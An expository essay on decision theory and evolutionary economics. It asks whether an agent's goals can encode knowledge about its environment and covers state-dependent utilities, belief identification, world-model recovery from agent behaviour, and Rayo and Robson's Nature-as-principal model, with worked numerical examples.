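# Whether an agent's goals can encode factual knowledge about its environment

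## What it would mean for a goal to contain a fact

Accounts of rational action usually distinguish an agent's beliefs, which represent how the world is, from its goals, which determine which outcomes it pursues. The two seem independent. A driver who learns that a bridge has collapsed changes her route but not her destination, and two people who agree on every fact may still want opposite things.

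The origin of goals complicates this picture somewhat. Animals want food, though almost none of them know anything about nutrition. Over many generations, natural selection favoured animals that wanted to eat, because eating kept them alive. An animal that inherits this desire behaves much as it would if it knew that eating would keep it alive, so the desire seems to function like a belief. Philosophers remarked on this in the seventeenth century, economists have since modelled it mathematically, and computer scientists have run experiments on artificial agents that inherit only a reward function. Whether such a desire contains a fact about the world depends on what "contain" means, and it can mean several quite different things.

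### Beliefs, utilities and rewards

An agent is anything that chooses between actions: an animal, a person, a program. Decision theory models its beliefs as probabilities, and the probabilities it starts with, before it has seen any evidence, are its prior. The theory models its goals as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. To evaluate an action *a*, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

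EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

This sum is the expected utility of the action. The University of Central Florida course notes *Utilities and rationality* define a rational agent as one that chooses actions to maximise its expected utility, "given its knowledge". Beliefs and goals affect the choice only through the products of probability and utility in the sum, so a higher probability can sometimes have the same effect as a higher utility.

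Many artificial agents begin with very little knowledge and have to learn what to do. *Chapter 13 Reinforcement Learning*, from Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, describes an agent that observes the state of its environment, receives rewards, and must learn from this experience how to maximise its total reward. The reward function is the rule that determines the reward, a number, at each step.

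An agent's designer, as the term is used here, is whatever sets its goals, whether natural selection, an engineer or a training process. The word implies no foresight. Fitness is the designer's measure of success, which in biology is the number of surviving offspring. Schulz (2014), in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, reports that a number of scholars have tied fitness and utility closely together because both refer to an organism's success in dealing with its environment. Utility is what the agent pursues, while fitness is what the designer's process favours. The two have to be kept separate here because an agent can do very well by one and badly by the other.

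An agent's goals can also be final, wanted for their own sake, or instrumental, wanted only because the agent believes they lead to something else it wants. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, uses the example of someone who wants his sister to get penicillin because he believes it will save her. If he came to expect that the injection would kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep the penicillin away. He would still want to save her, because that goal doesn't depend on a belief that it leads to something else. Other goals can outweigh it, though. Yudkowsky concedes that he would let his sister die if saving her meant that a black hole swallowed the Earth.

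### Three foragers

Suppose three foragers come upon the same food. Each assigns survival a utility of 10 and death a utility of 0, loses 1 unit of utility to the effort of eating, and expects to survive with probability 0.5 if it does not eat. The food is nourishing, and eating it raises the probability of survival to 0.9.

Forager A thinks that eating makes no difference. A meal would cost it 1 and bring it nothing, so it walks on.

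Forager C has the same goals as A but correctly believes that eating would raise its chance of survival to 0.9. It gains 10 × 0.4 − 1 = 3 by eating, so it eats. Food is an instrumental goal for C.

Like A, Forager B believes that eating makes no difference. But its utility function has a taste term, worth 4, that values eating apart from any consequence. B gains 4 − 1 = 3 by eating, so it also eats. For B, eating is a final goal alongside survival.

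Somebody who watched only this meal could not tell B from C, because the taste term is 4, which is exactly what an extra 0.4 of survival probability is worth to an agent that values survival at 10. A designer who could not give B the belief could get it to eat the same meal by giving it the taste.

Suppose all three foragers now receive evidence, from a source they trust, that eating this food lowers the chance of survival to 0.3. A forager's gain from eating is 10 × (*p* − 0.5) − 1 plus the taste term, where *p* is the probability of survival it expects if it eats.

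| Forager | Expected survival if it eats, before the evidence | Taste term | Gain from eating, before | Gain from eating, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| B | 0.5 | 4 | +3 | +1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0 | +3 | −3 |

C refuses the food, but B still eats it. B's desire substitutes for the missing belief at the first meal but not at the second.

B now holds the same belief as C, that eating makes death more likely, and it chooses correctly by its own utility function. But the evidence lowered the value of C's meal by 6 and the value of B's by only 2, because B never thought the food did any good and so had less to unlearn. The taste term did not change. B will keep eating as long as it puts its chance of survival above 0.2, while C stops at 0.6. If the designer's measure is survival, B gives up 0.2 of probability for a meal.

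B and C would respond differently to more than bad news. Suppose each forager has a hungry child whose survival it values as much as its own, and feeding the child takes the same effort as feeding itself. C feeds the child for the same reason it fed itself. B does not, because its taste is for its own eating and it expects the food to do the child no good. C can use its belief in any decision where nourishment matters, while B's taste affects only whether B eats.

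### Earlier versions of the argument

The contrast between C and B goes back at least to 1641. In the *Sixth Meditation*, Descartes contrasts the mind in its body with a sailor in a ship. If the two were alike, he argues, he would have "an explicit understanding" that his body needed food, just as a sailor sees that something on board has broken. Instead he feels hunger, which he calls a confused mode of thinking. He makes this argument to show how closely mind and body are united.

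In the *Dialogues on Metaphysics and Religion* of 1688, Malebranche gave a reason why hunger might be better than working out when to eat. Without hunger, people would have to examine how every nearby object related to the present state of their bodies to judge when to eat, what to eat and when to stop, and they could think about nothing else. They would also soon die, because their needs change faster than anyone can calculate. Malebranche concluded that God gave human beings short, lively signals to spare them the calculation.

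Smith states the argument in a general form in *The theory of moral sentiments* (1759). He holds that hunger, thirst and sexual passion prompt people to use the means to self-preservation and the propagation of the species "for their own sakes", without any thought of the ends they serve. In his view, nature has not left it to "the slow and uncertain determinations of our reason" to find those means. Smith's human beings also love life and dread death, so, like forager B, they have both survival and food among their final goals and need no belief to connect the two.

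Smith attributed the arrangement to an author of nature, and the modern versions attribute it to natural selection. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, showed that individuals can adapt quickly to unknown odds and reach the evolutionary optimum by using a utility function within a simple rule of thumb, without beliefs about probabilities.

*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) contains the formal model closest to the three foragers. Its agent can accept or reject an option, such as an opportunity to eat. If it accepts, it succeeds (survives long enough to reproduce) with probability *p*; if it rejects, it succeeds with probability *q*. Success brings a utility of *x*, and accepting brings a utility of *y* whether or not the agent succeeds. The agent sees only noisy signals of *p* and *q*, from which it estimates the difference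 *p* − *q* as δ. With *x* set to 1, it accepts whenever *y* + δ > 0, whereas evolution favors accepting exactly when the true difference *p* − *q* is above zero.

The foragers fit this rule if their numbers are divided by 10 and the effort is counted in *y*. At the first meal, C has δ = 0.4 and *y* = −0.1, and B has δ = 0 and *y* = 0.3, so both sums are 0.3. After the evidence, δ is −0.2 for both, so C's sum falls to −0.3 and B's to 0.1. Samuelson and Swinkels observe that if *y* were zero, people would eat because they understood that eating helps them survive and reproduce, and enjoyment would play no part. Their short answer to why selection would act on *y* when it could improve δ is that tastes are far easier to breed than understanding.

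### Three claims in one question

Someone who holds that B's taste contains the fact that food is nourishing may mean any of the following.

- **The correlation claim:** the goal correlates with the fact, so that an observer who inspected the goal could read the fact from it.
- **The as-if claim:** the goal makes the agent act as if it knew the fact.
- **The self-knowledge claim:** the agent itself can come to know the fact from its goal.

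In the correlation claim, a goal carries information about an environment when the two are statistically dependent and the way the designer set the goal produced that dependence. Suppose a food is nourishing in half of all valleys and useless in the rest. Selection has left a taste for it in nine out of ten foragers in the nourishing valleys and one out of ten elsewhere. If a biologist catches a forager of unknown origin, drawn from equal populations, and finds that it has the taste, she can raise her probability that it came from a nourishing valley from 0.5 to 0.9. The presence or absence of the taste gives about 0.53 bits of information about the forager's valley, where one bit would identify the type of valley with certainty. If mutation had instead given the taste to a random half of the foragers in every valley, she would learn nothing about the valley from finding it, even in a forager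 that the taste was keeping alive. Smoke carries information about fire in the same sense, though nobody calls smoke true or false, and whether a desire can be either is a separate dispute.

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, include this kind of dependence in their model. Nature, their metaphor for a long process of trial and error, has a signal *s* of lasting features of the environment, such as the value of fatty food as a source of energy, and sets the individual's utility function based on it. The individual has a signal *t* of local conditions, such as the position and strength of its prey. In one example, the best utility function is fitness minus a penalty that grows with the distance between the individual's action and *s*. An observer who could inspect that function could find *s* by finding the action with zero penalty.

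Inferring a fact from an agent's goal also requires some knowledge of what the agent believes. C has no taste for food, but it may well come from a valley where the food is nourishing. As Samuelson and Swinkels point out, the utility of an action should make up only the part of its evolutionary value that the agent doesn't already understand, and C understands all of it. A biologist who concluded from C's tastes that the food was useless would be wrong.

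The as-if claim concerns only behaviour, and on its own it is easy to satisfy. Rayo and Robson consider a utility function that assigns 1 to the best action in every circumstance and 0 to all the others. An agent with this function, which they call an automaton, would act as if it knew everything that mattered and would not need to reason. The as-if claim is therefore not very informative until someone specifies the range of situations in which the behaviour is supposed to match. B matches C at the first meal, but not in the cases of the bad food and the hungry child.

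Correlation and as-if behaviour can also occur separately. The forager with the randomly scattered taste eats as though it knew that the food was nourishing, yet its taste carries no information. If a taste worth 0.5 occurred in every nourishing valley and nowhere else, the biologist could infer from it exactly where a forager came from. But that taste would not outweigh the effort of eating, which counts as 1, so a forager with A's beliefs would still walk past the food.

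The self-knowledge claim is the strongest. B's taste does not change B's beliefs. If offered a bet on whether foragers that eat survive more often, B would see no reason to expect a difference. To infer "this keeps me alive" from "I like this", B would have to notice the liking and have some view of where it came from, such as that likings of this sort follow what kept its ancestors alive. The individual in Rayo and Robson's model does not make this inference. It learns its utility function before it acts, but it forms its expectations from *t* alone and does not use the function to infer *s*. Under their assumptions it still chooses the best action given both signals, so in their model the correlation claim and the as-if claim hold even though the agent does not know the fact.

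Descartes did infer a fact from an appetite. He writes in the *Meditations* that nature teaches him that his body needs food when he is hungry, and that he should not doubt there is some truth in this. He trusted the inference because he had already satisfied himself that the God who made him was no deceiver. A forager would need some comparable reason to trust whatever process gave it its tastes. Malebranche also trusted God but claimed less for the senses. He called them "false witnesses regarding the truth" but reliable guides to staying alive, so he accepted the as-if claim and rejected much of the self-knowledge claim. He did allow that the senses inform people of how surrounding bodies relate to their own, and for a hungry forager that relation is the fact in question.

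## How beliefs and utilities can be exchanged without changing behaviour

Forager B's taste successfully replaced a belief at one meal but failed to at the next. A designer can make a more reliable replacement by changing how much the agent cares about what happens in each possible state of the world. The altered agent then makes the same choices as a better-informed one whenever those choices depend on the states, even after new evidence.

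### Rescaling the states

The formula for expected utility is easier to work with here as a sum over states. A state *s* is a way the world might be that the agent doesn't control, such as the food being nourishing, and U(*a*, *s*) is the utility of taking action *a* in that state:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*)

The probability of each state can be multiplied by any positive number, which may differ between states, if the utility of every action in that state is divided by the same number. Each product of probability and utility stays the same, so each action's expected utility does too. The new probabilities may not add up to 1, but dividing them all by their total fixes this. That division multiplies the expected utility of every action by the same positive factor, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change.

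Suppose that eating is worth +1 if the food nourishes and −1 if it does not, and that walking away is worth 0. An informed agent gives the two states probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so it expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from eating. A second agent gives them 0.5 each. With the same utilities, it would expect 0 and have no reason to eat. If its designer multiplies all its utilities by 1.8 in the nourishing state and by 0.2 in the other, it expects 0.5 × 1.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8. The second agent still gives each state a probability of 0.5, but it now cares nine times as much about what happens if the food nourishes as about what happens if it does not. Economists use the term "state-dependent" for a utility function whose scale differs between states.

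Now both agents notice a bitter smell, which nourishing food gives off with probability 0.1 and the other kind with probability 0.9. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the matching likelihood and divides by the total. The informed agent's probabilities become 0.5 and 0.5, so its expected utility from eating is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The rescaled agent's become 0.1 and 0.9, so its expected utility is 0.1 × 1.8 − 0.9 × 0.2, which is also 0. With weaker evidence, where the likelihoods are 0.2 and 0.8, the expected utilities would be about 0.38 and 0.2, but both agents would still eat. The likelihoods multiply the same products of prior probability and utility in both agents, so the results differ only because each agent divides by a different total.

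A taste term adds a fixed amount to the utility of one action in every state, whereas rescaling multiplies the utility of every action in one state. For a single action, the two can produce the same utilities. An agent with even probabilities and a taste of 0.8 for eating has utilities of 1.8 and −0.2 for a meal, the same as the rescaled agent, so the bitter smell affects its behaviour in the same way. This equivalence fails if the agent has a second action that depends on the same state, such as feeding a child, which is worth +1 or −1 to the informed agent. It also fails for the meal itself if the agent with the taste starts with different probabilities.

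| Agent | Initial probability that the food nourishes | Eating, before the smell | Eating, after | Feeding the child, before | Feeding the child, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Rescaled | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Taste of 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Taste of 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.62 | −0.8 | −0.98 |

The last agent doubts the food from the start but has a stronger taste for it to compensate, and it keeps eating after evidence that leaves the others indifferent. The rescaled agent behaves as if it had the informed agent's beliefs in far more situations than an agent with any adjusted taste can. It would even pay as much as the informed agent to test the food, as long as the designer rescaled the cost of paying along with everything else.

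### Inferring probabilities from choices

Economists face the same arithmetic when they try to infer people's beliefs from their choices. In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2023) calls this a long-standing identification problem. Any other set of probabilities that gives every state a nonzero probability will fit the recorded choices equally well once the observer rescales the utilities to match.

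His example is a man paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological condition, who may recover within the year. His wife is indifferent between buying and not buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must put his chance of recovery at 90%. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If she values it twice as much in that case, her indifference implies that she puts his chance at about 82%. An observer can't tell from her willingness to buy insurance which probability she believes.

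The standard derivations of probability from preference, by Savage (1954) and Anscombe and Aumann (1963), assume that a prize has the same utility in every state. Utilities then can't be rescaled differently in different states, so only one set of probabilities fits the choices. The axioms include a testable requirement that a person's preferences between prizes don't depend on the state. Someone who prefers apples to pears when it rains must also prefer them when it's sunny. But a person can meet this requirement and still care twice as much about all fruit when it rains. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out that choices can be used to test whether a representation with state-independent utilities exists, but not whether it describes the person's actual beliefs and utilities.

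More than one kind of prize can be treated as having constant value. Suppose a gambler is indifferent between a dollar if party X wins an election and a dollar if party Y wins, and that a dollar will buy one euro under X and two under Y. If dollars have constant utility, the gambler thinks the parties equally likely to win. If euros have constant utility instead, a dollar is worth twice as much under Y, so the gambler must give X a probability of two thirds. Both descriptions use state-independent utility, and they predict the same bets. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane argued in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that the assumption of state-independent utility is therefore a convention, which choices between bets cannot verify, and Karni has taken the same view.

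In a letter to Aumann, which Tsakas quotes, Savage called this problem serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Some early theorists did not consider it a problem. According to *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022), they regarded state-independent utility as a normalisation that conveniently separates tastes from probabilities, and accepted that those probabilities might not be anyone's actual beliefs. That position is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict choices, but it doesn't help determine whether a fact is encoded in an agent's beliefs or in its goals.

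Attempts to separate beliefs from utilities use more than ordinary choices. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Karni, Schmeidler and Vind, 1983) also uses the preferences a person would have if the states had certain hypothetical probabilities, and requires these to be consistent with the person's actual preferences. Tsakas finds such methods cumbersome because they depend on choices that nobody faces.

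His own method uses a second uncertain fact as a proxy. Suppose the husband is in a drug trial, and his wife knows that he had an even chance of receiving the drug or a placebo. She cares greatly whether he recovers but, if he does, she doesn't care which he took. A bet on drug against placebo that counts only if he recovers has all its payoffs in one state, so the value of money in that state cancels out. Suppose such bets show that she would put the chance that he had the drug at three quarters if he recovers and one third if he does not. Given the even split, she must then put his overall chance of recovery at 40% and his chance of recovery on the placebo at 20%. The 20% is what she would have believed without the trial. The method still relies on the even split and on the assumption that she doesn't care about the treatment for its own sake, neither of which can be inferred from her choices.

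### Preferences over propositions

In Savage's theory, actions and states are separate things. Richard Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision* drops the separation. His agent gives a probability and a desirability to every proposition, including propositions about what it will do itself. If A and B cannot both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is a weighted average, which Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, writes as:

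Des(A or B) = Des(A) × P(A | A or B) + Des(B) × P(B | A or B)

The mathematician Ethan Bolker studied which preferences can arise in this way. In notes for a symposium on *The Logic of Decision*, Bolker (1998) describes the task as finding all preference relations that average, meaning that "A or B" always ranks between A and B. Such preferences usually do not fully determine the probabilities.

Demski's *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex* gives a geometric picture of this exchange, which Demski credits to Scott Garrabrant and an earlier observation by Vladimir Nesov. Each event E is a point on a graph, with its probability P(E) as the horizontal coordinate and P(E) × V(E) as the vertical coordinate, where V(E) is the event's expected utility. If two events are mutually exclusive, adding their coordinates gives the point for the event that either occurs. V(E) is the slope of the line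 from the origin to the point, so the agent prefers events with larger slopes. Rotating the graph changes the slopes but not their order, as long as no point crosses the vertical axis. The new horizontal coordinates, scaled to add up to 1, can then serve as probabilities.

In Demski's example a traveller can go left or right and may be in either of two equally likely worlds. In L-world the left path is worth +1 and the right path −1. In R-world the right path is worth +0.5 and the left −0.5. If each combination of world and path has a probability of 0.25, going left has an expected utility of 0.25 and going right −0.25. After a rotation of 30 degrees these become about 0.97 and 0.29, so the traveller still goes left. The beliefs behind the choice have become rather odd, however. At first the traveller's path had nothing to do with which world it was in. After the rotation, L-world has a probability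 of about 0.25 if the traveller goes left and 0.69 if it goes right. The utilities make up for this. The gap between the paths grows from 2 to 4 in L-world, but only from 1 to about 1.5 in R-world. (Demski gives 0.9 for the last figure, apparently a slip.)

Jeffrey's framework allows less freedom than rescaling by state, because the agent also has preferences about news. Suppose that before smelling the food, the informed agent and the rescaled agent each think they are equally likely to eat or walk away. The informed agent would rather learn that it will eat (0.8) than that the food is nourishing (0.5). The rescaled agent would rather learn that the food is nourishing (0.9) than that it will eat (0.8). So their preferences about news differ, although they always make the same choice between eating and walking away. Demski admits that it may be a little absurd to expect an agent to have preferences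 between any two events, including those it can't control. Even with all these preferences, the probabilities are unique only if the agent's utilities are unbounded both above and below.

Demski concludes that probability and utility are "inextricably intertwined", and that it is somewhat more natural to see probabilities as a measure of how much the agent cares about what happens in particular worlds. A commenter on the post compares this to practice in finance. An investor who thinks a boom and a slump equally likely, but values a dollar twice as much in a slump, will price assets like someone who values dollars equally in both and gives the slump a probability of two thirds. Another commenter objects that if a theory starts from preferences alone, there is no reason to call either resulting quantity a probability. A third prefers to justify probabilities by the consistency of beliefs and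 bring in utility afterwards. These objections have some force. The rotation shows that preferences don't separate belief from desire, but an agent may have other features that do, such as a record of what it has observed and how it revised its estimates.

### Averaging out what the agent cannot see

In all of these exchanges the agent still represents the hidden state. A designer can also remove it. Suppose that utility depends on what the agent observes (*o*), what it does (*a*) and a hidden variable (*h*) that it never observes. The designer can average over the hidden variable in advance:

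u′(*o*, *a*) = Σ P(*h* | *o*, *a*) × u(*o*, *a*, *h*)

An agent that maximises u′ makes the same choices as one that maximises u and works out the probabilities of *h*, because the second agent computes the same averages before acting. In the food example, with a prior of 0.9, eating bitter-smelling food has a utility of 0 and eating other food has a utility of about 0.98. An agent with these utilities likes food that doesn't smell bitter and needs no notion of nourishment. Nobody could tell from its choices whether it cares about nourishment or only about smells.

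Here all of the agent's knowledge about the hidden variable, including what each smell indicates, has moved into its goal. This makes the goal much larger. To match the original agent exactly, u′ needs an entry for every combination of observations the agent might make, which for twenty yes-or-no observations means over a million entries per action. A designer who averages over the smell alone gets a shorter list, but the resulting agent can't learn from anything else. If it moves to a valley where harmful food has no smell, it will eat the food no matter how ill other foragers look.

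Demski argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that an agent can attach expected values directly to events and update them as it learns, so it never has to calculate them by averaging utilities over complete descriptions of the world. A reviewer objected that the essay doesn't explain how the agent would build its propositions or revise their desirabilities.

### Where the exchange fails

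Rescaling utilities cannot compensate for a probability of zero, because the product is zero however large the utility, and Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero. A designer can compensate for a forager that merely thinks nourishment very unlikely. If the forager gives it a probability of 0.001, for example, matching the informed agent's 0.9 would take a factor of 900 in the nourishing state.

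The agent must also be able to distinguish the state in which food is nourishing from the one in which it is not, or it could not care nine times as much about what happens in the first. If an agent represents only colours and smells, the designer has no such state to rescale and would have to use a taste or an average like u′.

The rescaling must also cover every outcome that can occur in a state. If the designer multiplies the utilities of meals but not of money, the agent will eat as though the food were probably nourishing but bet as though the odds were even. If the designer rescales money as well, the agent's bets will match the informed agent's, because a coin won in the nourishing state will have nine times the utility of one won in the other state.

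If the two agents are asked what they believe and report their probabilities, the informed agent answers 0.9 and the rescaled agent answers 0.5. If they are instead paid for accuracy, and the rescaling also applies to the payments, the rescaled agent maximises its own expected utility by answering 0.9, as the informed agent does. The as-if claim therefore holds for all the rescaled agent's choices, but the self-knowledge claim fails because its probability is still 0.5.

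### Recovering a world model from behaviour

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can recover a world model from the behaviour of any agent that is competent at a wide enough range of goals. A world model here is an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state will lead to each possible next state. This result may seem to contradict the claim that beliefs and utilities can be exchanged without changing behaviour.

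The agent is given a goal and chooses its actions accordingly. It can see the full state of its environment. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its transition probabilities are fixed. A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth *n* or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

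To estimate the probability *p* that an action leads to a certain state, the observer sets the agent an either-or goal. The agent can begin with one action and then has to see the result occur at most *k* times in a fixed number of tries, or begin with another and has to see it occur more than *k* times. A competent agent picks the likelier option. The observer repeats the question for different values of *k*, and the value at which the agent switches shows roughly what fraction of tries it is prepared for. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

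√[2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

For *p* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, that is about 0.07 at a depth of 101 and 0.007 at a depth of 10,001.

The result is compatible with the exchange of beliefs and utilities because the observer knows the goal. Success counts as 1 and failure as 0 in every state, so the utilities cannot be rescaled. Planning derives behaviour from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from behaviour and a world model. Richens and colleagues derive a world model from behaviour and a goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that chooses between two treatments, where a hidden variable determines which one works and the agent's score depends on curing the patient. An observer who knows how the agent is scored can learn from its choice which treatment it expects to work. If the observer didn't know this, the agent might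 have chosen that treatment because it cares more about the patients whom the treatment would cure.

Some agents reveal no world model even when the observer knows their goals. Richens and colleagues prove this for optimal agents whose goals concern only the state immediately after their first action. They construct one that behaves optimally whatever the transition probabilities are, so observing it puts no useful bound on any of those probabilities. The food agents also decide one step at a time, but they face graded stakes, unlike the agents in the theorem. An observer who can vary the known stakes of a meal can find the odds at which the food agents stop eating.

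The behaviour of agents that can handle deeper goals may reveal a good deal about their environment, even if the agents are quite unreliable. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal depth the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

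*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the full state, provided δ is below one half. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the real states and the agent has to judge which are likelier. Cifuentes notes that an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world if its goals refer only to observations. The agent that maximises u′ has such a goal.

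Knowing an agent's goal is also not enough to predict its behaviour in a new environment if the observer has seen it in only one. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical system that has learned the exact effects of two treatments on its patients. They give two causal models that both fit everything the system has done and seen. If a second drug fixes the patients' blood pressure, one model gives an expected outcome of 0.8 for the first treatment and 0.4 for the second, while the other gives 0.2 for the first and 0.8 for the second. An observer who knows the system's goal therefore still can't know which treatment it will choose.

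Richens and colleagues take recovery to show that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. The informed and rescaled agents show why this caution is needed. An observer who assumed that both valued a meal at +1 or −1, and varied the stakes to see when each stopped eating, would infer a probability of 0.9 for both. That would be correct about the informed agent's belief, but for the rescaled agent it would combine an even prior with the weights its designer chose.

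## Why evolution would make animals want food and not only offspring

A designer can make up for a missing belief by changing an agent's goals, but that alone doesn't explain why natural selection would give animals a desire for food. Selection favours whatever leaves the most surviving offspring. A rational animal that wanted only offspring would want food only as a means to having them, and would eat whenever it expected eating to help. Real animals want food, warmth and sex for their own sakes, and people will accept fewer children to have more of other things. Rayo and Robson cite the demographic transition, in which incomes rose and fertility fell, as dramatic evidence of this.

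One explanation is that natural selection and individual learning draw on different information. Food has kept animals alive for many generations, and each animal would waste a great deal of effort by discovering this again. But an animal can't inherit knowledge of where food is today. A desire for food lets it act on both facts while knowing only where the food is.

### The model and its four scenarios

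The model is a principal-agent problem. Economists usually apply such models to cases such as a firm whose owner wants it run well but knows less than the manager about its daily business. Here Nature is the principal and the individual is the agent. Unlike an owner, Nature can choose what the agent wants. Both would gain if the agent had Nature's information, but Nature cannot communicate it.

The individual takes an action *x*, such as eating a certain amount. Its fitness *y* depends on this action and on a hidden state of the world σ:

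*y* = φ(*x*, σ)

Nature sets the utility function U on the basis of *s*, its signal of lasting conditions. The individual sees only *t*, its signal of local conditions, and chooses the action *x* with the highest expected utility given *t*. The action with the highest expected fitness given both signals is *x*\*(*s*, *t*). Nature has to find a utility function for each *s* that leads the individual to choose this action at every *t*.

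The model leaves out the process of selection itself and assumes that it has had time to finish.

Rayo and Robson consider four scenarios, which differ in whether the individual knows *s* and whether its utility function can vary with *t*.

| | Utility can vary with *t* | Utility cannot vary with *t* |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual knows *s*** | I: fitness alone works, and so does an automaton | II: fitness alone works |
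| **Individual does not know *s*** | III: an automaton works | IV: fitness plus a taste term works |

In scenarios I and II the solution is trivial. An individual that knows both signals and wants only fitness will choose the best action. Rayo and Robson reject this as a description of human beings because our ancestors lacked important information. Nobody is born knowing which mates have immune systems compatible with her own, or that this compatibility matters for her children. Human utility also depends on things other than fitness. For example, compatible mates appear to smell good, so a woman can choose one by smell without knowing anything about immunity.

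Scenarios I and III also allow the automaton, whose utility function rewards the best action in every circumstance. Rayo and Robson accept that human utility varies with local conditions to some extent, since a cold drink is more pleasant to somebody who is too hot. But people constantly draw inferences and change their choices accordingly, which an automaton has no reason to do. Rayo and Robson speculate that an animal that can infer what to do is more efficient than one with a huge list of fixed responses.

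Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, compares two ways natural selection could specify an individual's choices among *N* options. Listing the right choice for every pair would take *N*(*N* − 1)/2 entries, while giving each option a utility and leaving the comparison to the individual would take only *N*. For 100 foods, that is 4,950 entries against 100, and the list of pairs would be even longer if the right choice also depended on the weather or the season.

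That leaves scenario IV, in which the individual doesn't know *s* and its utility function doesn't vary with *t*.

### The theorem

The main theorem applies when higher values of either signal make higher values of σ more likely, and when this is also true of *t* on its own. Fitness must be a smooth function of the action with diminishing returns, and a higher σ must raise the return to every action. If the individual takes several actions at once, doing more of one must never lower the return to another. Under these assumptions the best action rises with both *s* and *t*, and the following utility function leads the individual to it:

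U(*x*, *y*, *s*) = *y* + α(*x*, *s*)

The taste term α depends on the action and on Nature's signal but not on the hidden state. For a single action, its slope is

∂α/∂*x* = −E[∂φ/∂*x* | *t*(*x*, *s*)]

where *t*(*x*, *s*) is the local signal that would make *x* the best action, given *s*.

In the proof for a single action, the best action for a given *s* rises with *t*, so each best action corresponds to exactly one local signal. Suppose eating 6 units is best for an individual that has seen signs of a mild shortage. Because this individual doesn't know *s*, it may expect another bite to raise or lower its fitness by some amount. Nature gives the taste term a slope at 6 units that exactly cancels this amount, so the individual has no reason to eat more or less. Nature sets the slope at every other level of eating in the same way.

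Now take a second individual that has seen signs of a worse shortage, for which 6 units is too little. The slope at 6 units cancels what the first individual expected from another bite. The second individual expects more from that bite, so its expected utility is still rising at 6 units. The opposite happens above its best amount, so its expected utility rises up to that amount and falls beyond it.

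With several actions, the taste term is a sum of separate terms, one for each action. It needs no terms for the hidden state or for combinations of actions.

Rayo and Robson also prove that utility equal to fitness alone generically fails, meaning it could work only by coincidence. An individual that wants only fitness knows only *t*, so it bases its choice on *t* alone. But the best action also rises with *s*, so for any given *t*, the individual's choice can be best for at most one value of *s*.

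The theorem doesn't settle how much of an individual's utility counts as taste. Fitness depends on the action, so the same utility function could be written in terms of the action and the hidden state, with no separate term for fitness. Rayo and Robson therefore measure Nature's contribution in a way that doesn't depend on how the function is written. They calculate how fast the individual's expected fitness, given its own information, changes with its action at the action it chooses. For an individual that maximises its expected fitness, this rate is zero.

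### A worked example

Suppose that an animal has to decide how much fat to store for the winter. The winter will require an amount σ, and storing too much is as bad as storing too little, so fitness is −(*x* − σ)². Nature's signal *s* reflects past winters, and the animal's signal *t* reflects the present autumn. Each signal equals σ plus a random error with a normal distribution, the two errors are independent, and there is no other information about σ. The precision of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its error. If λ is Nature's share of the total precision, the best action is a weighted average of the signals:

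*x*\*(*s*, *t*) = λ*s* + (1 − λ)*t*

The taste term follows from the general formula. If storing *x* is best, the animal must have seen the signal *t* = (*x* − λ*s*)/(1 − λ). Knowing only this signal, it would expect σ to equal *t*, so it would expect fitness to change with *x* at the rate −2(*x* − *t*), which is 2λ(*x* − *s*)/(1 − λ). The slope of the taste term is minus this rate. Integrating it gives the utility function:

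U = *y* − [λ/(1 − λ)] × (*x* − *s*)²

Suppose *s* = 10, *t* = 4 and λ = 0.75. Nature's signal is then three times as precise as the animal's (with variances of 1 and 3, for example), and the coefficient λ/(1 − λ) is 3. The animal expects the winter to require 4 units, so, apart from a constant, it maximises −(*x* − 4)² − 3(*x* − 10)². It stores (4 + 3 × 10)/4 = 8.5 units. An animal that knew both signals and wanted only fitness would store the same amount, 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5 units.

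By its own estimate, the animal with the taste gives up a lot of fitness for something it likes. It would expect a loss of 3, the variance of its signal, if it stored 4 units, but it expects a loss of 4.5² + 3 = 23.25 at 8.5 units. Given both signals, however, the expected loss is only 0.75 at 8.5 units and 21 at 4 units, so the taste prevents a mistake.

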